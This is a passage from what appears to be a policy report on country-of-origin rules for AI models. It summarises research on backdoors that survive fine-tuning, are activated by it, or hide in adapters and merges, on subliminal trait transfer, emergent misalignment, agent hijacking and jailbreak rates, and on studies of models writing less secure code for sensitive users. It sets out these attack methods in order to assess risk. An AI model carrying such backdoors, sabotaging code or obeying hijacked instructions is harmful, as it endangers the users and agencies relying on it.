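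A derivative can also belong to a different category than the original model. If a contractor fine-tunes a fully open model on private data, outsiders can't inspect everything that went into the result. The original may still count as an open component, but that doesn't help anyone check the new training.

### What a fine-tune can inherit from its base

There is no public evidence that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor or that Composer 2 inherited one, though experiments show that such inheritance is possible.

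*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) was an early demonstration that tampering can survive fine-tuning. The researchers altered BERT, a small language model from Google that companies often adapted to sort text into categories. A victim then fine-tuned the altered model on their own clean data. In the tests on film reviews, adding a rare trigger word to almost any negative review still made the finished classifier label it as positive. The attackers had chosen changes that fine-tuning was unlikely to undo.

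Fine-tuning can even activate a hidden behaviour. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues trained models to behave normally as released but to misbehave once someone fine-tuned them, for example by inserting advertisements or refusing reasonable requests. They simulated a user's fine-tuning during training and rewarded the behaviour they wanted to see afterwards. A company that tested such a base model before adapting it would have found nothing, and its own fine-tuning would then have activated the bad behaviour.

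But many backdoors fade, as the pretraining experiments showed. The closest parallel to Cursor's situation is the backdoor that Hu and colleagues carried through clean post-training, since Cursor also took a pretrained model and trained it extensively further. But Cursor's training was far larger and included additional pretraining, which had slowly weakened one of the backdoors Souly and colleagues planted. Nobody has published a test of whether a backdoor could survive this much training in a trillion-parameter model.

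Training that never includes a backdoor's trigger removes the backdoor only if other changes to the model happen to disrupt it, so more training doesn't guarantee its removal. Overt behaviour is easier to remove. Perplexity knew which political questions R1 avoided and could train directly against that avoidance, but it couldn't have done the same for a trigger it didn't know about.

Inheritance also changes the algebra in the first section, which assumed that switching to a domestic model removes all of *f*, the risk of a compromise arranged by a foreign government. Suppose that the domestic model has a foreign base, and that a share *s* of those compromises survives the later training. The origin rule then backfires when

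(*sf* + *o*)(1 − *d′*) > (*f* + *o*)(1 − *d*).

In the earlier example, where *f* equals *o* and checks originally catch 60 per cent of compromised models, the rule did harm only if the share caught fell below 20 per cent. If half the compromises survive (*s* = 0.5), the rule does harm once the share falls below about 47 per cent. If they all survive, any loss of scrutiny makes the user less safe.

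### A sound American base with a bad add-on

Lawmakers give less attention to the reverse case. An agency might download genuine weights from Meta or OpenAI, then load an adapter from an unknown developer because it improves the model's handling of tax forms. The base model's country of origin would still be correct and its checksum would still match, but neither check covers the adapter.

A small adapter is enough to change how a large model behaves. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one to train Meta's largest chat model of the time to stop refusing harmful requests, with a single graphics processor and less than $200. The model's refusal rate on two sets of such requests fell to about 1 per cent, and it stayed about as capable. Chinese models have the same weakness. According to Bot Mutiny, the House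 chairmen's report gives an estimate of $4,400 for cutting the refusal rate of the latest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

A tester could find a missing safeguard by asking a few harmful questions. An adapter that misbehaves only in response to a trigger is a greater concern. Dong, Xue and colleagues built such adapters in *The Philosopher's Stone* (2023). When the trigger appeared, the adapters could make a model produce text the attacker had chosen or misuse its tools. The researchers also kept or improved the adapters' usefulness at their advertised tasks, so that people would have a reason to download them.

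An attacker can add a backdoor to an existing adapter. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* (2024), Liu, Liu and colleagues trained an adapter that contained only a backdoor, then combined it, without further training, with adapters that other people had made for ordinary tasks. The combined adapters kept both the useful skill and the backdoor. Someone could therefore upload a backdoored copy of a popular adapter as an improved version.

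Developers may not know that a model they have fine-tuned is harmful. Betley, Tan and colleagues showed this by accident in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security flaws but didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to a selected set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave none. When the researchers included the flawed code only alongside a trigger, the hostile answers also appeared only with the trigger.

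These were all experiments on models that the researchers controlled. They show that a third party can compromise a sound American base model cheaply, but not how many public adapters are compromised. Because an adapter is a separate file, a user can at least remove it and compare the model's answers with and without it. That isn't possible once someone has merged the adapter into the base model's weights and published only the result.

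### Merging weakens some backdoors

A compromise in any contributing model could reach the merged model, but merging may also weaken it. If the merge uses *λ* = 0.3, it includes only 30 per cent of the compromised model's change, and a backdoor may need more than that to work.

Arora, He and colleagues proposed merging models as a defence against backdoors in *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024). They merged backdoored language models with other models that performed the same task, and reported that the attacks' success rate fell by about 75 per cent on average. They didn't need to know the trigger or have a clean copy of the compromised model. Some of the other models could also have backdoors, as long as these were different, because merging diluted each one.

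But an attacker who expects a merge can prepare for it. In *BadMerging* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors in image classifiers usually failed after merging, because the merge scaled them down. They then trained a backdoor to work at many strengths, from a small fraction of the malicious change to all of it. This version survived merging and could affect the merged model's performance on tasks that other contributors had supplied.

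Merging defends against a backdoor whose maker didn't anticipate it, but gives much less protection if the maker did. It also complicates a model's nationality. A merge of five Llama fine-tunes might have contributors in five countries, some known only by a username, but the result would count as American under an origin rule based on the original developer.

### Subliminal learning

A buyer who inspects a teacher model's outputs before training on them can still end up with a distilled model that inherits the teacher's hidden traits, an effect that Cloud et al. (2025) found and called subliminal learning.

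Researchers instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't just numbers in the right format, and used 10,000 of the rest to fine-tune a second copy of the model without the owl instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. Copies trained on numbers from a model without the instruction didn't show this increase.

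The same thing happened with a harmful trait, when the teacher was a model that had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code, as in the experiment by Betley and colleagues. Although the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, the student gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

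The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. For example, a Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano didn't pick up the teacher's preference. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other, and OpenAI told the researchers that both started training from the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student both start with weights *θ*₀, and the teacher acquires its trait by moving a small distance *ε* in the direction *u*. Let *J*(*x*) describe how the model's output for an input *x* responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output then changes by about *εJ*(*x*)*u*. If the student takes a small training step to match the teacher's outputs, by the usual squared-error measure, it moves in the direction

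*v* = E[*J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)]*u*,

where E is the average over the inputs in the training data. To see whether this takes the student toward the teacher's trait, multiply the two directions together:

*u* · *v* = E[‖*J*(*x*)*u*‖²] ≥ 0.

An average of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. It moves at least partly in the same direction unless the trait had no effect on the outputs in the training data. The calculation holds even if those outputs aren't about owls, but only if the student has the same *θ*₀ as the teacher, and therefore the same *J*. If the two models start from different weights, the student's steps can point in any direction relative to *u*.

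Cloud and co-authors proved a more general version of this and tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student trained only on images of random noise, learning to copy teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. It could then identify more than half of real digits correctly. This didn't work when the student and teacher started from different weights.

The calculation covers only small steps, and the effect seems fragile in language models. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that it depended on a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things, and that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. But Phantom Transfer, the poisoning attack mentioned in the previous section, is a modified form of subliminal learning, and its designers reported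 that it worked across different models and survived paraphrasing. A different base model therefore gives buyers some protection, but not a guarantee.

Distillation is a much less reliable way to pass on an ordinary backdoor. De Muri, Vero and colleagues explain in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) that a teacher shows the planted behaviour only when it sees the trigger, and a rare trigger is unlikely to appear in the questions that the student's developer asks. Without examples of it, the student doesn't learn the behaviour. The researchers got around this by building a trigger from several common words, which appeared individually in the distillation data often enough for the student to learn the response. An attacker would have to anticipate distillation and design the trigger for it.

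### American ancestry in Chinese models

If distillation counts as lineage and US government allegations are true, many Chinese models are partly American. The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hid who was sending the queries.

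The advisory alleges that Moonshot used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. If that's right, Composer 2's ancestry runs from an American model to a Chinese one and back to an American one. Anyone applying a strict lineage test would have to decide whether the first American stage counts.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been public since January of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong. These errors don't refute the broader allegation, which covers several companies and a longer period, but they suggest that the lists are a poor basis for tracing any one model's lineage.

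Developers use distillation to transfer capabilities, and it can clearly transfer visible habits too. There is much less reason to think an American model's hidden traits passed to Kimi. The two models presumably started from different weights, so the basic form of subliminal learning probably wouldn't work between them, and Moonshot's questions would probably never have included a secret trigger.

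The agencies also recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" to customers they suspect of distillation, so that the resulting models turn out worse. A Chinese developer might unknowingly train on the altered answers, and an American company could then choose that developer's open-weight model as its base. The altered data would have come from an American company, but neither the buyer nor the developer would know it was there. Nobody has reported a case of this, and Cursor had chosen Kimi K2.5 months before the advisory came out.

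## Are domestic models compromised less often?

Supporters of origin rules often assume that domestic models are safer. Checking this would require knowing what share of each country's models are compromised before any user tests them. Officials and companies have published plenty of research on Chinese models, but most of it does not measure this share.

### What to count

A base rate of compromise could be measured by developer, published file or download, and the choice can change which country looks worse. For example, Country A's models might be so popular that strangers publish many tampered copies, but few people download those copies. Country B might have fewer tampered copies, but two of its developers might have released compromised models that many people use.

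| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 20 | 20 |
| Developers with a compromised release | 1 (5%) | 2 (10%) |
| Published files, including copies | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Compromised files | 200 (2%) | 20 (1%) |
| Downloads | 10 million | 2 million |
| Downloads of compromised files | 10,000 (0.1%) | 40,000 (2%) |

Country A looks safer than Country B if you count developers or downloads, but less safe if you count files. The developer figure matters most to an agency that uses only official releases, while the file figure matters more to someone who picks compressed copies from a hub without much thought. The download figure comes closest to measuring a whole economy's exposure, although it includes repeat downloads.

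Anyone counting compromised models also has to assign each case to a country. If Chinese hackers made the fake OpenAI page on Hugging Face, it could count as American because it used OpenAI's name, or as Chinese because of the attackers.

It also isn't always obvious what counts as a compromise. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Most people who download such a model presumably want the safeguards disabled, so it isn't acting against its user, even if it's dangerous to everyone else.

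### Adding up the routes

Suppose there are several ways to compromise a model, and route *i* succeeds with probability *q*ᵢ. If the routes are independent, the model escapes all of them with probability (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₙ), so the total probability of compromise is

*Q* = 1 − ∏(1 − *q*ᵢ).

*q*₁ stands for sabotage by the developer or its government, and the other terms cover poisoned web data, altered copies, insiders working for someone else, and bad fine-tunes. An origin rule mainly affects *q*₁. In the first section, *f* was the part of *q*₁ that a foreign government arranges, and *o* combined the rest.

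For example, if *q*₁ is 1 per cent and four other routes have probabilities of 0.5, 1, 0.2 and 0.8 per cent, *Q* is about 3.45 per cent. Setting *q*₁ to zero lowers *Q* to about 2.48 per cent. But *q*₁ isn't zero for a domestic model, since an American executive could also order a hidden change.

The routes aren't really independent. A company with poor security is probably more exposed to both intruders and insiders, and a famous model attracts more attackers of every kind. When the same models are vulnerable to several routes, the total is lower than the formula gives, because some models are compromised more than once while others aren't compromised at all. But the total must still be between the largest *q*ᵢ and the sum of them all, which in the example is between 1 and 3.5 per cent.

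An insider can also weaken a data filter, which makes it easier for an outsider's poisoned pages to get through. A single successful attack might then count as both an insider and an outsider attack.

The risks to different models also aren't independent. Developers in both countries train on Common Crawl, so one well-placed set of poisoned pages could affect many models at once, as could a serious breach of Hugging Face. Both countries' base rates might stay near zero for years and then jump together. Casper and colleagues also point out that a long supply chain, often across several jurisdictions, makes it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor. Someone in one country can therefore raise the base rate of another.

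### What the US government has tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates Chinese models for the US government. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes large differences in security.

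One CAISI test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model then complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

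An agency would have good reason to avoid a model with these weaknesses. But the weaknesses aren't evidence of tampering, because a developer that spends too little on security training can produce them without meaning any harm.

The weaknesses also vary between Chinese companies. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on that model. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held up better than other Chinese open-weight models, though not as well as closed American ones. Its safeguards against misuse were less consistent, as it refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused when CAISI had it develop working exploits step by step.

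Some of the gap with American models may come from the software around the models. CAISI tested the closed American models with their companies' extra safeguards switched on, including separate programs that screen for dangerous content, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers from downloaded weights. That's a fair comparison of what a customer would get, but not of the weights alone.

None of the benchmarks CAISI lists for GLM-5.2 searches for a planted trigger. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 to find out how well the model could hack and whether its safeguards would stop it, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A model could pass or fail all of these tests whether or not it had a backdoor.

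Officials also worry that attackers will use capable Chinese models against other people. The foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks where, according to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is a serious concern, but the model did what its user wanted, and banning American agencies from running DeepSeek wouldn't stop criminals from using it.

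### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports the finding that people most often mistake for proof of a backdoor. CrowdStrike's researchers gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied a short description of who the code was for, such as a bank based in Taiwan or a government organisation in the United States. The description had nothing to do with the task, so it shouldn't have affected the quality of the code.

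The researchers tested 121 combinations of organisation and place and sent each prompt five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. They used the full downloaded model rather than DeepSeek's website or app, so any effect had to come from the weights.

When the prompt had no added description, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. In one case, R1 built a complete web application for a Uyghur group but left out any check on who was logging in, so anyone could have opened the page for managing users' accounts.

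CrowdStrike calls the Tibet result an increase of almost 50 per cent. The relative increase is 43 per cent, or about eight more flawed answers per hundred. Each combination produced 250 answers, so if R1 answered every time, roughly 68 were flawed, compared with 47 or 48 at baseline. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3 per cent of the time. Across 120 combinations, chance should therefore produce about two increases of this size. But CrowdStrike found several significant effects, which were especially common for topics that Beijing considers sensitive, and chance doesn't explain that pattern well.

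Another language model graded the code. A human checked 85 of its grades and found it 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Its mistakes would normally make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one.

CrowdStrike's researchers think it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. They suggest a form of emergent misalignment, the effect Betley and colleagues found when narrow training made a model broadly hostile. Censorship training meant to make R1 follow the Chinese government's line may have unintentionally taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, which then made the code it wrote for them less secure.

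A deliberate backdoor would probably also look different from R1's flaws. An attacker wants a flaw that appears reliably and that they know how to exploit, but R1 just made modestly more mistakes of various kinds. That's still bad for a Tibetan organisation using it, and a buyer who knows about the problem should choose another model.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It had much the same biases as R1, and they were often stronger. An origin rule would count this model as Chinese, although its original weights came from Meta, a California company.

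### Booz Allen's test with government users

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American government contractor, ran a similar experiment in May 2026 with a more alarming trigger. *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, to test whether they write worse code for the US government. Doing this deliberately would be close to what people mean by sabotage.

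| Model | Developer's country | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | China | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | +20% for one, +5% for the other |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | No change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | −18% |

Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. Yet it didn't see the models insert backdoors, and it says it has no proof that the flaws were intentional. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) notes that the company sells AI evaluation services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its results could still be right, but they shouldn't be treated as settled until someone else repeats the test.

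The table is weak evidence about countries. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, including the American one. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 as the base for Composer 2. The test included only one American model, so it cannot show whether Claude's improvement is typical of American models or specific to Claude.

Booz Allen's technical appendix raises more doubts. The company ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, and it attributes the gap to refusals. If a model refuses more often for some users than for others, the code it scored may not be comparable across users. Booz Allen also repeated each scenario at most 15 times, so the result for any one combination of model, task and user rests on few programs, and a rise of 5 per cent could easily be noise.

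The appendix is also inconsistent about how often Chinese models refuse requests concerning China. Booz Allen wrote 20 requests for tools that a US agency might want, in pairs that differed only in whether they concerned China or Russia. It states that every Chinese model refused the China version in all cases and complied with the Russia version, but its chart shows the Chinese models refusing between 8 and 80 per cent of the China-related tasks on average. The Chinese models probably do avoid these topics selectively, though less consistently than Booz Allen claims.

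### Censorship is a separate problem

The clearest difference between Chinese and American models is political censorship. Chinese law requires it, and CrowdStrike showed that some of it is in the weights. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time. In some of these cases, it planned the task in detail in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using Chinese models to test methods for extracting hidden knowledge, because their developers actually trained them to withhold information.

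Censorship varies a lot between models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models helped with political claims, including 50 factually well-supported claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of harmless requests but only 18 per cent of those critical of China. The gap between these two rates was 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models.

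A model's behavior can also depend on who runs it. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's answers on Chinese politics differed clearly from those of other models, but answers from the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither version stood out on sensitive American topics. But most of the comparison models were Western, and a different set might have given another result.

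Censorship also doesn't always pass to a derivative. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the answer from CTGT's model was that the evidence showed they existed. CTGT sells customised models, though it says the ones it ships to customers don't use Chinese models.

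If every censored model counts as compromised, Chinese models will be compromised much more often than domestic ones, and one can show this without looking for backdoors. But that rate doesn't measure the risk a security officer is concerned with, since a model that refuses to discuss Taiwan may still sort invoices reliably.

### No confirmed backdoor

Semafor reported in July 2026 that the fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models "has never been established with any solid evidence". CyberScoop's October account of the DeepSeek order mentions no discovery of a backdoor. Similarly, there is no publicly known case of an insider planting a backdoor in an American model's weights that the developer then released. Classified evidence could show otherwise for either country's models.

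Finding no compromised domestic models is reassuring only if someone has searched thoroughly with tests that can detect compromise. Banerjee and Aarne think that testing a model only by asking it questions is unlikely to reveal even a basic backdoor. Methods that examine the model's internal workings do better, but they are expensive to run on very large models, and an attacker can design a backdoor to evade them.

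A clean record may be only weak evidence that backdoors are rare in a country's models. Suppose researchers test 20 randomly chosen models from one country and find no backdoors. Even if their test never misses one, as many as 14 per cent of the country's models could have backdoors, since at that rate there would be a 5 per cent chance of drawing 20 clean models. If the test catches only one backdoor in ten, there would be a 12 per cent chance of finding none even if all 20 models had backdoors (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

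### Hub scans and false alarms

Model hubs and security firms also scan published files for malware. Although these scans cover far more models than any laboratory test, their totals are a poor basis for estimating how often models are compromised, mainly because of false alarms.

Suppose a hub has a million files, of which 100 are malicious. A scanner catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean files. The hub then reports 10,089 suspicious files, of which more than 99 per cent are harmless. A headline that treated this total as the number of malicious files would exaggerate the problem about a hundredfold.

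False alarms could also distort a comparison between countries. A scanner that looks for risky features will flag many harmless pickle files, because that format can run code. If one country's developers use pickle more often, their files will get more warnings even if nobody has tampered with them. To correct for this, a scanning company would have to inspect a sample of the flagged files by hand and publish its false-alarm rate for each file format.

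The totals also leave out most backdoors in weights and chat templates, which these scanners aren't built to find. Scanners that examine weights, such as Tanveer's, have a false-alarm problem too. Some of the truly malicious files on a hub are researchers' demonstrations.

Scan totals would be most useful for finding out whose names attackers use. The best-known impersonations used American names, EleutherAI in 2023 and OpenAI in 2026, but two cases can't show that attackers prefer American names, particularly when English-language media are more likely to report on a fake OpenAI than a fake Qwen. Attackers have reason to choose any name that many people search for, which includes both OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen. Casper and colleagues report more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face for OpenAI's largest open-weight model, and Qwen is also very popular.

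### Unequal searching

Researchers also look for problems in some models much more than in others. If a country has *N* models and a base rate *r*, and researchers examine a share *s* of those models with a test that catches a share *d* of the compromised ones, the number they can expect to find is

*N* × *r* × *s* × *d*.

Suppose China and the United States each have 1,000 models, and 1 per cent of each country's models are compromised. Researchers examine half of the Chinese models but only 5 per cent of the American ones, using a test that catches one compromised model in five. On average, they will find one compromised Chinese model and 0.1 compromised American models. Someone who counts only these discoveries will conclude that Chinese models are ten times as likely to be compromised.

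Dividing by the number of models examined would fix this example, but differences in *d* are harder to correct for. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen rightly ran the same prompts on Western models, but they built their lists of triggers largely around subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, so the tests were much better at finding a Chinese model's political quirks than an American one's. A fair test would also include topics that American companies train their models to treat cautiously. CrowdStrike's researchers say other models may have similar biases with their own trigger words.

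Booz Allen also had more to inspect in most of the Chinese models, because DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax show users their reasoning before the answer. That reasoning revealed that MiniMax had produced unusually buggy code after citing a rule against military work and proceeding anyway. Booz Allen couldn't read Claude's reasoning, so it would have missed a similar episode there. Outsiders can also examine the internals of a Chinese open-weight model, but not those of a closed American one.

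Government policy adds to the difference. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and the House chairmen want more of them. There are sensible reasons for this focus. American companies already test their own models and work with CAISI on testing, while a Chinese company is unlikely to give US officials the same help. But some of the work on American models stays private, so the public still learns more about problems in Chinese ones.

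A single test can then become an entry in an incident database. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents and hazards. The OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) is an entry based on the Booz Allen study, with an AI-written summary. It lists Kimi K2.5 among the models that write significantly more vulnerable code for US government users, although Booz Allen found no change for Kimi. Anyone counting incidents by country would add this entry, including its error about Kimi, to China's total.

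Researchers search Chinese models more closely than domestic ones, but that doesn't show that Chinese models are safe. They may get more scrutiny because they are riskier, and better tests might find backdoors that nobody has noticed.

### Two plausible hypotheses

Domestic models are plausibly compromised less often. The Chinese government can pressure a Chinese developer in ways that an American company can more easily resist, and American courts and journalists probably deter some insiders from tampering with models. CAISI's hijacking results suggest that the American companies whose models it tested put more effort into security than DeepSeek did in 2025. Companies that are careful about one kind of attack may be careful about others, although nobody has shown this for backdoors.

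It is also plausible that domestic models are compromised more often, because attackers target the models their victims use. If American agencies use only American models, a foreign intelligence service that wants access to those agencies has more reason to recruit staff at American laboratories, poison the data they collect and imitate their releases. Ordinary criminals can also exploit a famous American name. On this view, an origin rule might raise the rate of compromise among the models it favours.

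Neither hypothesis is based on a measured rate, and measuring one would be difficult. Even with a perfect test, researchers would need about 2,300 randomly chosen models from each country to reliably distinguish a base rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent. They could collect that many files from a hub, but neither country has close to 2,300 companies training large models from scratch.

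## Does a trusted-origin label lower scrutiny?

Nobody has measured how often each country's models are compromised, so users' own checks on the models they adopt matter a lot. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a national label changes how carefully users check. The closest evidence comes from surveys of engineers, an experiment on public trust in American and Chinese chatbots, and research on other labels, such as website seals and software signatures.

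### Complacency, budgets and bait

A label can leave users less safe in several ways, which are easy to confuse because all of them start with trust.

| Effect | What happens | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Users feel safer, so they test less | The share of compromised models that checks catch falls |
| Budget shift | An organisation moves a fixed amount of testing time elsewhere | The share caught falls for some models and may rise for others |
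| Bait | Attackers imitate or break into trusted suppliers | More of the trusted models are compromised, however carefully users check |

The budget effect can happen without anyone feeling safer, and it can go in either direction. Suppose a team has 100 hours to test five domestic and five foreign models, and testing a model for *h* hours catches a compromise with probability 1 − e^(−*h*/10). If the team gives every model ten hours, it catches 63 per cent of compromises. If it gives each foreign model 16 hours and each domestic one four, it catches 80 per cent of the foreign compromises but only 33 per cent of the domestic ones. That split could be sensible if foreign models are much riskier.

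A complete ban on foreign models might do the opposite, because the team could then spend 20 hours on each of the five domestic models and catch 86 per cent. But if paperwork for the ban took 60 of the 100 hours, each model would get only eight, and the share caught would drop to 55 per cent.

### How engineers choose models

Engineers already relied on developers' reputations before the current origin rules existed. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people who used models from Hugging Face. The interviewees commonly chose models from leading technology companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they believed those companies cleaned their data carefully. Most also took a model's popularity as a sign that other people trusted it.

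The engineers typically tested models by fine-tuning a few candidates and comparing them, but they were looking for the one that did the job best. Ten of the 12 complained about missing information, while only three brought up security or privacy risks. Users also had little help confirming who had published a model, since Hugging Face had verified the identity of just 199 of its 6,243 organisations. Twelve interviews can't show how common these habits were, and engineers may have become more careful since.

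*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent evidence from a September 2025 meeting of ten software security practitioners. Their organisations often chose outside models based on company agreements and internal checks, and also considered where data was stored and whether lawyers approved. For ordinary open-source software, participants wanted a company such as Google or GitHub to publish lists of audited components so that smaller teams could do less evaluation themselves.

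Checking a model less is reasonable if someone competent has already checked it. A user who checked less because a model passed an origin rule would save the same effort, but nobody would have audited the model.

Some buyers don't seem to care much about origin. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the House committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, according to Uren. According to the foreword to the joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), another House committee warned in 2012 about equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Phone carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Buyers who ignore warnings about foreign equipment may not find an American label very reassuring either.

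Security practitioners in *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also described checking a model's answers by comparing them with published standards, running other tools and reproducing suspected flaws in an isolated environment. But these practitioners look for vulnerabilities for a living, and someone can check every answer a model gives without asking where the model file came from.

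### The same chatbot with two nationalities

The nearest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*. In April 2026 they had 403 American adults debate OpenAI's GPT-4o about government surveillance or social media. They told some participants that the chatbot was DiscoveryAI, developed by an American company, and told the others that it was a Chinese chatbot called ZhengheAI.

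Before the debate, participants gave the "American" chatbot higher scores than the "Chinese" one for human-like trust, which covers whether a system is honest and means well. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the American-label group would trust the chatbot more than one from the Chinese-label group about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label had no effect. The label didn't affect ratings of the chatbot's competence.

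The chatbot shifted people's opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale overall, with no significant difference between the labels. Participants also offered counterarguments about as often in both groups. Liu and colleagues had enough participants to rule out all but fairly small differences in persuasion.

This is mild evidence against the complacency argument, because people trusted the Chinese chatbot's motives less but didn't examine its arguments more closely. However, debating social media is very different from deciding whether to install a model on a government network. The participants were members of the public rather than engineers, and they had no file to inspect. The experiment also had no unlabelled chatbot, so it can't show whether the American label raised trust or the Chinese one lowered it.

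### The word "safe"

Engineers respond strongly to explicit security labels. Keras, a popular toolkit for building models, has a "safe mode" intended to stop a model file from running dangerous code when someone loads it. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, surveyed 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models. They showed respondents two code snippets that differed only in whether safe mode was on.

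Average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on. The number of people worried about unwanted code fell from 44 to eight. Only four of the nine cybersecurity specialists surveyed were among those eight.

Some of this confidence was justified, because safe mode does block a known danger. But Digregorio and colleagues had found ways to run code despite it, which Keras's developers then worked to close. Hugging Face also marked two of the team's malicious test files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their format. In the survey, 39 of the 53 people said loading a model from a hub like Hugging Face would make them more comfortable.

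The survey measured how comfortable people said they felt, and someone who feels comfortable may still run every check that company policy requires. People saw both snippets in the same survey, which may have encouraged them to give different answers for each. A national label might also have a much smaller effect than "safe mode", because "American" is at most a hint about security rather than a direct claim.

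### Do the rules demand less of admitted models?

Complacency matters less if the rules require tests anyway. The American rules described earlier don't require any particular security test for the models they allow, but they don't always set lower requirements for domestic models.

GSA's June draft came closest to a double standard. According to Crowell & Moring, it would have allowed incidental foreign components only if they didn't introduce security or foreign-control risks. Contractors would therefore have had a reason to examine foreign components that might not have applied to American ones. The final clause requires contractors to use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors, as FedScoop reports, with no stated exception for American companies.

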